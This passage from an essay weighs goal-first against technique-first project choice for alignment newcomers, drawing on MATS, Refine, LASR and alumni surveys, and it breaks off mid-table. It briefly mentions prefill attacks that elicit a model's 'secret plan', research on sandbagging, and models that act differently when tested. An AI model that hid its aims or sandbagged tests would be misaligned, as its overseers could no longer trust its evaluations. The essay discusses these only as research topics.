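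Requiring a proxy task also excludes problems that don't have one yet. Nanda's team thinks detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words is extremely important, but hard to study productively until people know what such models will look like. In these cases the team usually recommends waiting. Wentworth could call this streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy to study, even though the team has a reason for it. One commenter on the team's post accepted the comparison and recommended looking under the lamp post first, because you will find the keys faster if they are there. This seems fine for one person's first project, but if everyone did it, nobody would develop ways to study the problems that are out of reach now.

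### Choosing a proxy task without taste

Choosing a good proxy task still takes research taste, which newcomers mostly lack. In a companion post, Google DeepMind lists finding good proxy tasks as its own research area, which suggests experienced people find it difficult too.

They also disagree about particular tasks. In a "prefill attack", a researcher writes the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works surprisingly well on current models. A commenter argued that smarter models will learn to look out for it, so testing the method on a model deliberately made aware of the trick would be more informative. One of the post's authors was happy to test such a narrow prediction on such artificial models, but preferred real ones where possible and doubted that open-ended exploration of artificial ones would find much that generalises.

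A newcomer can avoid most of the difficulty by borrowing. The companion post contains several theories of change and some tasks that go with them:

- Extract a secret that a model knows but won't reveal. Cywinski and colleagues have released models for people to practise on.
- Change what a model learns in training without changing the training data or the score it is trained to improve.
- Switch a model's evaluation awareness on or off.

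Two MATS fellows, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, worked on the second kind of task. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several methods failed before they found that removing unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training worked. Because the goal was fixed, they could spend their time on methods and still get practice at being wrong.

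Other people can also borrow from a public list, and the team warns that many researchers will have the same ideas about a discovery that has gone viral. But *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people were working on this pragmatic kind of interpretability, so a fellow could probably still find a task that few others had tried.

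When a fellow takes on a task someone else chose, the theory of change is also someone else's, but the fellow can still practise judging it. Before the first experiment, they could write down three ways to succeed at the task without making any model safer, and ask their mentor which is most likely. If the mentor immediately thinks of a fourth that is worse than all three, the fellow has learned something about research taste.

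## How do fellowship mentors order the two?

A fellow who takes on someone else's task relies on that person to judge whether it matters, at least for a while. Mentors differ in how long they allow this. Some want newcomers to build skills first and think about importance later. Others set the goal themselves and ask the fellow to do the work. A few have asked fellows to argue that their project matters. Many fellowships mix these approaches, sometimes within the same stream.

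### Skills first

Nanda gives newcomers to mechanistic interpretability a timetable with three stages:

1. Spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, such as coding a small language model from scratch and learning the main techniques.
2. Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After each one, take at least an hour to go over what worked and what went wrong.
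3. Move gradually to larger projects, in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, change project unless the current one looks truly promising.

Importance becomes a consideration only with the larger projects, when he wants people to pay more attention to how useful a project would be and to practise having their own ideas. He suggests setting aside an hour to write down at least 20 ideas before looking for the best.

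Someone who uses all 200 hours allowed for the basics would spend five weeks on them full-time and begin the larger projects after seven to nine weeks. A fellow on a ten-week program who started from nothing would then have one to three weeks left for an important project. The timetable therefore suits a fellowship only if fellows do most of it before they arrive.

Switching projects by default stops newcomers from spending months on their first ambitious idea, and they can still extend a good project over several sprints. But the rule favours problems that show promise within two weeks, and in Schulman's experience the first results on a new idea are usually disappointing. Beginners who follow the rule strictly will probably end up working on fairly tractable problems, even once they start thinking about importance.

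The timetable also begins after someone has chosen interpretability, and that choice may affect the importance of their work more than any later one. A recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning the basics. He answered that a weekend project would teach most people more about whether interpretability suited them than a lot of reading would. But he added that trying things helps less if someone mainly wants to think about theories of change. This is a big exception, since many people enter alignment to prevent a catastrophe. He suggests that they look at other areas too. He thinks AI control and scalable oversight seem neglected compared with interpretability. AI control aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to, and scalable oversight helps people supervise work they can't easily check.

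### Nanda's MATS stream

Nanda's stream at MATS puts much of this training before the main programme. In his 2025 call for applications, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asks candidates to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. They can study for as long as they like beforehand.

The best 32 or so then join a paid, five-week online phase. For the first three weeks they work part-time, learning what they think they need and trying out projects together that last several days. For the last two they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. About eight people go on to a 12-week phase in Berkeley, where each pair writes a paper. MATS announced the same two phases for summer 2026, with nearly three months between them, in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025).

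Nanda tells beginners not to worry about taste, but he judges applicants partly on it, which he says includes choosing interesting problems. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because he also publishes a long list of suggested problems, and applicants can borrow one, as he tells beginners to do.

Nanda starts from goals, and MATS's *Neel Nanda* outlines for his fellows the same pragmatic approach that his team recommends to other researchers. A fellow who takes a problem from his list therefore practises with small, quick experiments in an area Nanda chose for its importance.

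Only about one in four people in the online phase advances, based largely on the sprint. This gives each pair a good reason to pick a project that will look impressive within two weeks. Nanda says he values scepticism, and he thinks well of careful negative results, which should help. Still, it must be hard to abandon a project on the eighth day of a ten-day sprint when a place in the main programme depends on it. Sprint work can still be useful to people who don't advance. In an earlier round, Nanda helped eight to ten of them write papers based on their sprints.

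### The mentor supplies the goal

Many mentors do most of the judging of importance themselves, which avoids the question of when a newcomer should start. Nanda describes his main role as lending fellows his research taste while they develop their own. He thinks the skills take a long time to learn but very little time to use, so a mentor can improve a project a lot in a short meeting. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or only 18 hours over the 12-week phase.

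Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who went on to work for him at Google DeepMind, also mentors at MATS. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, he tells applicants that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to execute quickly. He would like fellows to arrive with execution skills, which Nanda says people learn fastest, and he can provide the judgement that takes longest to develop.

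Other MATS mentors supply more or less of the goal:

- In a stream on scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims, the mentors set the general direction. They told applicants for MATS's autumn 2026 programme that they didn't yet know exactly what the project would look like by September.
- In a stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens, the mentors offer a short list of projects and discuss with fellows which would suit them best.
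- At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, the mentor and fellow decide together, taking account of the centre's research goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows there work on several projects.
- The mentor of a London theory stream, which MATS's *Stream overview* describes, expects to spend the first few weeks finding projects that match fellows' interests.

The pitch session for Anthropic's MATS stream gives fellows a wider choice. For summer 2026, MATS promised pitches from dozens of researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations, and fellows could pitch ideas too. After the trial week, each fellow receives a project, and whoever pitched it becomes their primary mentor and makes the main decisions about its milestones. In Anthropic's own four-month fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentors also pitch ideas, and fellows choose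 one and shape it with them.

LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, uses its first week to help participants learn to choose a project. In this "week 0", they learn about a handful of projects and criticise them, including how each research agenda might turn out to be useful. They then state their preferences, and LASR matches them into teams of three or four, which spend the other 12 weeks writing a paper. LASR tells applicants that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and acknowledges that people often need many years to learn which projects are promising.

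The two trial weeks probably teach different things. Someone who spends a few days on an experiment mostly finds out whether they can get an early result, which tests tractability. LASR's participants get more practice at judging importance because they compare how several projects could help. But in both programmes, experienced people choose most of the projects on offer, so newcomers get little practice at noticing good problems on their own.

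### What a borrowed goal teaches

When mentors supply the goal, beginners don't have to make a judgement they can't yet make well. In a discussion of early research careers, one commenter guessed that over 95% of new PhD students in AI at Berkeley have bad ideas for projects, even though the university is very selective. The commenter thought this was largely because students don't know earlier work, misunderstand the field's aims, or lack intuitions that come from hands-on experience. If this is roughly right, a fellow who spends ten weeks on a mentor's second-best idea will usually do more useful work than one who pursues their own.

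A fellow who receives a finished project may not learn to have better ideas, because they see which problem the mentor chose but not the ones the mentor rejected or why. In the post under discussion, a researcher finishing a PhD in AI governance recommends writing out at least ten ideas and asking someone more senior to rank the best few. People who present a single idea tend to get polite interest, which doesn't tell them much. A fellow with an assigned project could still do this for their next one. If they rank the ideas themselves first, they can see where their mentor disagrees and ask why.

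Fellows who adopt a mentor's goals also adopt the mentor's mistakes. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS. Some of the earlier ones may have taken goals from him that he has since given up, such as complete reverse-engineering. They would still have learned to run experiments, but a fellow who had learned only to trust his judgement would have had no way to anticipate the change.

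Another commenter in the careers discussion said that young physicists heard for decades that the foundations of quantum mechanics were a bad topic for a PhD and that they should get on with calculating. Many followed this advice and acquired a taste for difficult calculations. The commenter thinks much of the groundwork for quantum computing could have come sooner if they had ignored the advice. Nobody can check this guess, but the same thing could happen in alignment. A newcomer might drop an unusually good question for a mentor's worse one, and after a few years of training would no longer think they had lost anything.

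Borrowing a mentor's goal also makes fellows' mistakes more alike, so there is a bigger risk that they will all be wrong at once. Suppose that a mentor picks a worthwhile goal 60% of the time and a newcomer does so 30% of the time. (These figures are invented.) If eight fellows each do a project on one mentor's goal, an average of 4.8 projects will be worthwhile, compared with 2.4 if they choose their own goals. But there is a 40% chance that all eight projects will be worthless, compared with about 6% if the fellows choose independently.

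A programme can reduce this risk by having many mentors. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, so no single mentor's mistakes should affect most of the cohort. This helps less if the mentors work at the same few organisations and share the same assumptions.

MATS also expects fellows to become more independent over time, pursuing their research "with high autonomy" in the extension. It estimates that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension and that this accounts for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. The extension could give them plenty of practice at choosing problems, but Nanda's fellows use it to finish their first paper and only sometimes publish a second. So a fellow could spend a productive year at MATS without ever choosing a problem without help.

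### The fellow makes the case

MATS has also asked fellows to defend their projects in writing. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, fellows in winter 2024–25 had to submit a research plan, including a theory of change, about a month into the ten-week programme. By then they had already chosen their projects, so the plan was more of a check on that choice. It could still be useful, because a fellow who couldn't explain why the project mattered had about six weeks to change it.

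MATS had former fellows grade the plans from the winter 2023–24 cohort, and the median score was 76 out of 100. That score is weak evidence of how well fellows argued for importance, because under the marking scheme MATS published in 2024, a plan could get 76 with full marks for its activities and outputs and only 60% of the marks for the threat and theory of change. Interpretability featured in 52% of the cohort's presentations, so having to write a theory of change evidently didn't push most fellows away from a popular area. Those fellows may have had good arguments for it, or their mentors may have worked on it.

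MATS now describes the requirement more loosely. For winter 2027, its *Frequently asked questions* still mentions a plan around week six of 12, but not a theory of change.

Individual mentors can ask fellows to justify their choice of project much earlier. The biosecurity mentor who lets fellows scope their own projects must approve the choice first, to make sure it is useful and viable. If necessary, the fellow can try several projects in the first week before picking one. This seems better than waiting for a research plan in week four or six, because the fellow still has nearly the whole programme left if the mentor says no.

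In some theoretical work, fellows may have to judge importance early. One mentor in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it takes to trust an AI system, rates applicants roughly by multiplying their philosophical skill by their mathematical skill. An excellent mathematician with no philosophy could be acceptable, but might struggle to tell which theorems would be useful or interesting. The mentor aims to settle on a topic with each fellow by week two.

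The table compares several programmes. A blank cell marks something that the programme's public description leaves open.

| Programme | Length | Who picks the project | When the choice becomes final | Theory of change required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 10 weeks | Usually fellow and mentor together | | Yes, about a month in |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Varies by stream | Varies by stream | |
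| MATS, Anthropic stream, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | Mentors and fellows pitch, then fellows state preferences | Week 2 | |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Fellows choose from mentors' pitches | | |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | Participants state preferences, then LASR matches them into teams | End of week 0 | |

Programs with a blank in the last column may still have considered importance. LASR, for example, says that all its projects will focus on a concrete threat from advanced AI, so somebody has to consider whether each project does before participants see the list, though participants don't have to make the argument themselves.

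### Does MATS train too little originality?

Fellows who spend all their time on other people's goals might not learn to have original ideas. MATS addressed originality in a public exchange in 2023, after a reader had asked for many more seminars on the philosophy of science, scientific method and research strategy. One of the programme's directors replied that MATS was trying to develop three things in its fellows:

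- Breadth, which includes reviewing the literature, learning a range of tools and noticing gaps.
- Depth, which includes forming testable hypotheses and carrying out the research.
- Originality, which includes identifying threats, working backwards from a goal to something a researcher can do now, and proposing solutions and then trying to break them.

MATS had run several workshops on research strategy the previous winter, and staff had regularly helped fellows with it individually. The director said that MATS would run more in the summer, along with some on originality, but that it didn't endorse "maximizing originality". In MATS's view, good original research comes from combining broad knowledge of many disciplines with deep technical knowledge and careful thought about how to find things out.

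The reader thought that five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, were probably enough given the time and resources available, and wanted most of the effort to go into existing approaches rather than more original theories. The MATS director was less confident and partly defended originality, because there was some chance that the field would need radically new approaches.

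This is a reasonable answer, but it describes what MATS was trying to teach and doesn't show that fellows became more original. A few workshops also seem unlikely to have much effect on someone who spends the rest of ten weeks on a mentor's project. Individual help may matter more. MATS now has research managers who meet most fellows every week and help with research strategy, among other things, so a fellow who doubts a mentor's goal can at least discuss it with someone who didn't choose it.

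### Sherburn's checklist

Fellows can also question a project themselves before they commit to it. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists what Dane Sherburn, a former MATS fellow, considers when he compares projects:

1. Can he tell a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI?
2. Can he explain the research question in a few sentences?
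3. Could the results change his mind, or does he already know roughly what he will find?
4. Could his mentor, or someone else he could find, give him useful guidance?
5. Will he get feedback within the first day or week?
6. Can he run experiments efficiently, for example by using an existing model instead of training one?
7. What data, models, computing power or money does he need, and how likely is he to get them?
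8. Does the project excite him?
9. Does it fit into the time he is willing to spend on it?
10. Could it increase the risk by making AI more capable?
11. How easily could he leave if it isn't working or he finds something better?

Only the first and tenth questions are directly about whether the project would make the world safer. Most of the others are about tractability. A fellow who gave every question equal weight could choose a project that passes ten of them but has no believable explanation of how it would reduce risk. It would be safer to reject anything that fails the first question and use the others to choose between the projects that remain.

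Sherburn likes to go further on the first question and estimate how many "microdooms" a project would avert, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A reader doubted that a one-person project would avert a whole microdoom, which by one estimate would be worth spending about $1 million to avert. Another suggested counting in nanodooms, a thousand times smaller, and pointed out that averting even one is like saving eight of the people alive today. A newcomer would have to invent most of the numbers, so the total wouldn't mean much. The exercise could still be worth an hour, because the fellow has to write down each step between the experiment and a safer world, and may notice that one is very unlikely.

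The checklist works quite well on the ten-week fellow's steering project. "What else can steering vectors do?" meets most of the criteria for convenience, but there is no account of how answering it would reduce risk, and hardly any result would change anyone's mind. Asking whether steering can make a model behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use is almost as convenient, and there is a plausible account of how it would reduce risk, because developers could learn more from their safety tests if the answer were yes.

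## What happened to fellows who started each way?

This advice is harder to judge because nobody has tracked the fellows who took it. The only evidence is a few first-person accounts and some alumni surveys, and the most detailed account comes from fellows who started with a goal.

### Three fellows and the most important problem

In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe their first three weeks in John Wentworth's stream in an early MATS cohort. They set out to find the most important problem in alignment, and then a good way to learn about it.

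Working alone, each of the three fellows wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard and drew an arrow down to each problem that makes it hard. They repeated this for each of those problems until each had a large tree. Then they merged the three trees, looked for broad problems that many branches shared, extended the result separately and merged again. They kept finding that they had no exact definition of concepts such as agency, optimisation or value.

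They planned to find a general method for turning intuitive concepts into mathematical ones. They called this finding a concept's "True Name", and they would start with toy cases, such as roundness or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile. After reading Jaynes's textbook on probability and talking to Alex Turner, who later worked on steering vectors, they decided the project was no good. Next they wanted to develop a better version of information theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, asked for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment, and they didn't have one.

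After two rounds of working down from a broad goal, they started their third idea from a technique. Training a language model further with reinforcement learning seems to make it more inclined to pursue goals. They planned to look at which of the model's weights changed, and put some of them back to their old values to see how its behaviour changed.

The fellows blamed their false starts partly on having avoided existing research so that it wouldn't influence the tree. They later thought they should have included the obstacles other researchers had run into, and they now suggest making one tree before reading and another afterwards. They also blamed poor feedback. To test the True Names method, they would have had to ask people to use it on roundness and see how well those people did. They concluded that it is probably a bad sign if technical alignment research looks a lot like psychology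 and academic philosophy.

The fellows also gave up on finding the single most important problem. They had only a rough tree and little understanding of alignment, and they thought people mostly learn which problem matters most by doing research. They recommend finding a set of very important problems and then using any clever idea for tackling one of them. This is close to how Hamming said great scientists work. The fellows add that their advice applies less to people who have research experience or are already very sure which problem matters most.

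One reader joked that they would soon overthrow the "tyranny of the Hamming question" in favour of curiosity and tractability, but they still wanted every problem in the set to be very important. The first rule on their new list of heuristics was not to dodge the hard part of alignment, and the second was to get fast feedback.

### The best project he had heard yet

Wentworth told the three fellows that True Names was the best project he'd heard yet, which excited them. When they later decided it was a silly thing to work on, they wondered whether he had misunderstood it, wanted them to learn for themselves, or was too hungry to think, since they had asked him right before lunch. The real reason, they wrote in a coded footnote, was that theirs was among the first projects in the cohort he had looked at, and the others were even worse.

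They could have avoided this by asking Wentworth how many projects he had heard so far, or whether he would spend his own time on theirs. Newcomers who borrow a mentor's taste have to interpret what the mentor says, and they can easily mistake a comparison for an overall judgment. Imagining what Wentworth would say was more useful to them. When they ran out of heuristics for their list, Chu put on his hat, pretended to be him, and added five more within a few minutes.

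The group doesn't seem to have published any results from the third project. One commenter had warned that the group couldn't tell changes in agency from changes in ability, changes in goals or random noise, and suggested starting with much smaller models. The group agreed to try the easy version first, but thought they could learn something without exact definitions.

At least part of their question was answerable. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters in all ten models and seven training methods tested. Training only those parameters recovered the model's test accuracy. These results don't identify which changes make a model more agentic, the part the commenter expected to be hard.

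The case doesn't clearly count against starting with goals. The fellows dropped two bad projects in less time than Chan spent on his tree-shaped network, and they felt they understood alignment better after each attempt. But the two projects took three weeks, nearly a third of a ten-week fellowship. The fellows were also lucky to have conversations with Turner and Yudkowsky that helped them drop the projects quickly.

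### Refine

In 2022, Adam Shimi tried a more ambitious version of this at Conjecture, an AI safety company, where he ran Refine, an incubator for people who might develop their own approaches to alignment. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues for the incubator on the grounds that the field needed far more conceptual approaches, but the available mentoring centred on a few existing ones. The first cohort ran from August to October. Conjecture planned to teach participants very little and give them a lot of feedback on their own ideas.

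In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scores the programme zero out of five on his goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas. A few weeks after it ended, two participants were pursuing their own research, but it wasn't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

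The score makes Refine look worse than it was because Shimi was measuring originality, so a participant who had joined an existing project on an important problem would also have counted as a failure. The five participants published about 25 posts. AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* lists several, including one on treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and had got more out of it than from what they would otherwise have done. Some alignment researchers thought participants ended up with a deep understanding of the problem, but others were negative. Some participants had worked in alignment before the programme.

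Shimi thinks he made mistakes at every stage:

- He advertised mostly to effective altruists and rationalists, which was never going to get him a linguist or a sociologist.
- He should have selected harder for people who could generate ideas, learn from mistakes, put up with the difficulties of independent research, and wanted to start on conceptual alignment immediately. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these.
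- He and the participants spent most of their time on his own frameworks and on feedback. He now thinks they should have started with a broad tour of existing research, explicit exercises on theories of change, and finding as many holes as possible in ideas about alignment.

He also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what needs doing to solve alignment, for them to answer later. He had his own plan for working on that question, so he didn't run a second cohort.

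Refine and the three fellows both had trouble partly because newcomers tried to be original before they knew what others had tried. That is a good argument against starting with a goal in this way, but a fellow who takes an important problem from a mentor doesn't need to be original in the same way. AFFINE, an intensive retreat on the fundamental difficulties of alignment, is a more recent attempt at similar training. Its organisers wrote their retrospective a month after the first seminar, which is too early to judge its effect on careers.

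### Shorter accounts from both sides

No technique-first fellow seems to have written anything as detailed or as unflattering as Garrett's group did. Their published accounts of their fellowships are mostly short testimonials. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* includes several, along with what each person did next.

Nina Panickssery worked under Evan Hubinger in summer 2023 and published a paper on steering Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The paper won an award at a major conference, and she later became a research scientist at Anthropic, where she has mentored other newcomers on alignment projects. Joseph Bloom, one of Nanda's fellows, wrote a widely used software package for sparse autoencoders. He now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that recently published research on detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Marius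 Hobbhahn's early posts covered topics such as double descent, a pattern in how a model's errors change as it gets bigger. He went on to run Apollo Research, which he says almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS.

If these people did start from techniques, it doesn't seem to have kept them from moving on. Bloom, the clearest example, went from building tools to working on a problem that plainly matters for safety. But MATS doesn't say how any of them chose their first project, so calling them technique-first is partly a guess based on what they made. Panickssery may have started with a behaviour she wanted to change and picked steering afterwards.

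Thomas Larsen's account supports starting with goals. Before MATS he was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked maths and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. He joined Wentworth's stream in summer 2022 and thinks he learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone. Afterwards he felt able to focus on the most important parts of the problem. He later left technical research to found an AI policy organisation, much like Alice in Wentworth's story, though he may have left for different reasons.

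Larsen is also a mild counterexample to the persistence claim, since he gave up a topic he had chosen for enjoyment. But MATS picked all these testimonials for a page that advertises the programme, so they are unlikely to include a fellow who spent three years writing trivial steering papers or failing to define agency.

### What the alumni surveys show

Alumni surveys should, in principle, include less successful people too. In its call for applications for winter 2027, MATS reports 631 alumni and over 215 publications, and says that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Earlier, when it had 446 fellows, it put the figure at about 80%. The drop could mean that more people are leaving, that newer cohorts find it harder to get jobs, or only that the counting method changed. MATS doesn't explain how it calculated either number.

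MATS gave much more detail in 2024, when it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got replies from 72 people, or 46% of them. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they made up 78% of respondents, or about 56 people. Since there were roughly 157 alumni in total, the survey alone only puts the true share somewhere between about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, and 90%, if all of them were.

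In that survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the LessWrong forum, so an account of two abandoned projects might count as a publication.

Another survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. According to an unsigned analysis of the MATS data, successful alumni were more likely to reply. The analysis's own numbers also need care. It lists 94% of the most recent group as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at frontier AI companies, which is only possible if nearly everyone counts as both. Its written summary puts the share at safety organisations at 50% to over 80%.

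The 2025 replies are more useful for understanding how MATS helped. Thirty-two people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellow could get the last three from either kind of project, so getting a good job afterwards is weak evidence that they started the right way.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including some on policy and journalism, and estimated that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. He judged this quickly by eye, with help from AI tools, and calls it a rough indication. People who have left the field also have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship on their profile, and some people in the data were still fellows. Clay found that 11% went on to do another fellowship, though only 7% of those from MATS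 did.

None of these sources gives the share of alumni who kept their fellowship topic. In the published replies to the 2024 survey, one person was continuing research from MATS as a graduate student at Oxford, and another was trying to turn a MATS idea into a PhD project. A third had become a postdoc on topics unrelated to alignment, and others were considering governance. One respondent had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quick, tractable ones, especially those that connected with other people's work. MATS chose which replies to print, so counting them wouldn't show how common each path was. But it asked all respondents about their theory of change and how they were trading off immediate impact against building experience, so the full set of answers could be worth rereading for this question.

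### Why nobody can tell from these figures

Nobody seems to have compared fellows by whether they started from a goal or a technique. The figures above can't provide that comparison because they don't record how anyone started. Even if MATS recorded this, several other problems would make the comparison difficult.

Only about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 got an offer, so many alumni might have done well anyway. Applicants also choose which mentors to apply to, so comparing Wentworth's fellows with Nanda's wouldn't separate the effect of the starting method from the effects of the mentor, the research area and the sort of person who wants to work on each. Adjusting for what people put in their applications wouldn't remove most of this problem, because MATS (2026) found that applications explain only around a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows. The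 programme has also changed, and one pilot participant remembers it as more open-ended than later rounds.

Most of the data also covers only a short period. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of 42 fellows had published in a cohort that had had about two years to do so, compared with 12 of 87 in the latest cohort, which had had six months. Even two years is short for testing the persistence claim, which is about whole careers.

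The biggest gap is that no survey measures how important the fellows' work is. A fellow who works in AI safety could be working on almost anything, including the small sparse autoencoder papers that Nanda now calls a fad. Counting publications would probably favour technique-first fellows, since their experiments give results sooner, and could do so even if all those results were useless.

### A comparison a fellowship could run

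A fellowship could assign the starting method by lottery. This would be easier to justify than giving some fellows deliberately trivial projects, and it could work like this:

1. Each mentor who takes part accepts at least two fellows and chooses one research area for both, such as evaluation awareness.
2. A lottery decides how they start. One fellow gets a problem and has to find a method. The other gets a technique and has to find a question in that area worth answering with it. They get the same amount of help and the same deadline for a first result.
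3. Before the lottery, at the end of the fellowship and a year later, every fellow writes a two-page proposal for what they would do with the next six months.
4. Somebody removes the names and any mention of the fellowship project. Researchers from outside the stream then score the proposals without knowing how each fellow started.

MATS already does something close to much of this. It has had former fellows grade research plans, and its application process has included a test of research taste, which could show whether the two groups were similar to begin with. If both fellows work in one area, a difference between them is less likely to come from one getting a more important topic. However, the comparison would then test the effect of starting method, not the whole persistence claim.

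When mentors rate MATS fellows on several qualities, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in their ratings, according to MATS. Someone scoring a research proposal might similarly rate it as important because they like its clear experiment. To avoid this, one group of researchers could score importance from a summary of the problem and the hoped-for result, while another scores feasibility from the full plan. Each group should include people who disagree about alignment, perhaps one who thinks like Wentworth and one who thinks like Nanda, and report their scores separately. Both groups should also score a few example proposals first, so that they don't rate a proposal highly only because the others were worse.

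Fellows may not stick to the starting point the lottery assigns them. Wentworth once drew names from a hat to form teams, and Garrett ended up with one teammate recovering from COVID and another busy with other projects. The fellows asked Wentworth to rearrange the teams, and he readily agreed. A fellow who hates their assigned start should also be free to switch, but the analysis should still count them in their original group. Otherwise the technique-first group might lose the fellows who cared most about importance, and the method would look worse than it was.

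The main practical difficulty is numbers. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so most streams are too small to learn much from alone. The fellowship would have to hold a lottery within each stream and pool the results. The number of fellows needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The other numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For a difference of half a standard deviation, each group needs about 63 people. If 25 fellows in each cohort volunteered, this would take about five cohorts, which is less than two years now that MATS is moving to three a year. A difference half as large would take about 20 cohorts, or nearly seven years, and by then newcomers might be choosing between quite different goals and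 techniques.

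## Which circumstances change the answer?

Newcomers can't wait years for that comparison, but they can consider their own circumstances. Even mentors who like technique-first work don't recommend it in every case. Perez names some conditions that favor it, and others in which he would think about the problem for longer before running experiments.

### When quick experiments pay

Perez's way of working depends on experiments that are quick and informative, such as sending prompts to a commercial model. Money can make some slower experiments quick too. Kane (2026), in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, describes leaving two GPUs (the chips that run AI models) working for eight hours overnight, then realising that 32 GPUs could do the same work in half an hour. Both options use 16 GPU-hours, but with the faster one he could plan his next experiment the same day. This works for a batch of independent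 runs, but not for a single long one.

A newcomer without funding can also afford fewer experiments than a MATS fellow. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week for each fellow in Kane's cohort, and a few who were doing reinforcement learning spent over $40,000 in three months. Kane had assumed he could pay for his own experiments out of his salary if MATS turned him down, but he now thinks he mostly couldn't have.

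Perez also considers how much of the easy work other people have already done. Around the time of GPT-3, few alignment researchers were studying language models, and he thinks trying things got people further in a day than reasoning from first principles. In a crowded area, such as protecting image classifiers from manipulated pictures, he would tell collaborators to spend more time reading.

Balesni suggested that technique-first work suits the early days of a field and that alignment was moving past that stage. Perez added that easy work appears again whenever a clearly more capable generation of models arrives, or when models gain a new ability such as running code. He encourages all his collaborators to play with new abilities as they come out. But everyone else gets the new model at about the same time, so the advantage of trying it early probably doesn't last long.

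It can be hard to tell from outside whether an area is crowded. Kane says he learned only by chatting to other fellows over dinner that people were already working on two ideas he would otherwise have pursued. Perez recommends a 30-minute conversation with anyone who seems to be doing the same project. He expects the two groups will nearly always have somewhat different problems in mind. If the problems are the same and the other group has already made progress, he would join that group or work on something else.

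Quick experiments help much less when the question is conceptual, such as which kind of misbehaviour a team should demonstrate. If the aim is to persuade policymakers, Perez would ask people who know them what policymakers would find convincing.

Perez also gives urgency as a reason to start from the problem, as he did with adversarial robustness. When developers need a solution before they build more capable models, the order in which problems will arise matters more than which has the easiest first experiment.

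The fellow with ten weeks may find that these conditions support different choices. Steering takes little effort, but many people have already tried it, which is a reason to read more before starting. If a developer releases a much more capable open model in week two, the fellow could reasonably spend a few days steering it just to see what happens. Making models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use is more urgent, so it is probably the better problem to return to afterwards.

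### A worked example

The choice also depends on how much time a newcomer will have to use the skills they gain. In this example, which uses assumed numbers, the value of a month's work is how well the person carries out the research multiplied by how important it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

- The technique-first newcomer starts with an execution of 0.3 on a project with an importance of 0.1, which is worth 0.03 a month. After six months, their execution rises to 0.6. With probability p, they switch to a problem with an importance of 1. Otherwise they stay at 0.1.
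- The goal-first newcomer works on a problem with an importance of 1 throughout. Their execution is 0.1 for six months, because the problem is hard and they learn more slowly, and 0.4 after that.

Over T months in total, the two paths are worth

technique-first = 6 × 0.03 + (T − 6) × (0.6p + 0.06(1 − p))

goal-first = 6 × 0.1 + (T − 6) × 0.4

The goal-first newcomer is ahead by 0.42 after six months. After that, the technique-first newcomer gains 0.54p + 0.06 − 0.4 a month on average. Setting the two totals equal gives

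p = (0.34 + 0.42 / (T − 6)) / 0.54

Over 12 months, starting with a technique is better only if the newcomer has at least about a 76% chance of moving on to something important. Over 36 months, the threshold falls to about 66%. The studies of scientists' careers don't show whether the real chance is above or below these thresholds, because they track which topics scientists work on, not how important those topics are.

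The break-even point is quite sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row of the table after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Break-even p over 12 months | Break-even p over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.76 | 0.66 |
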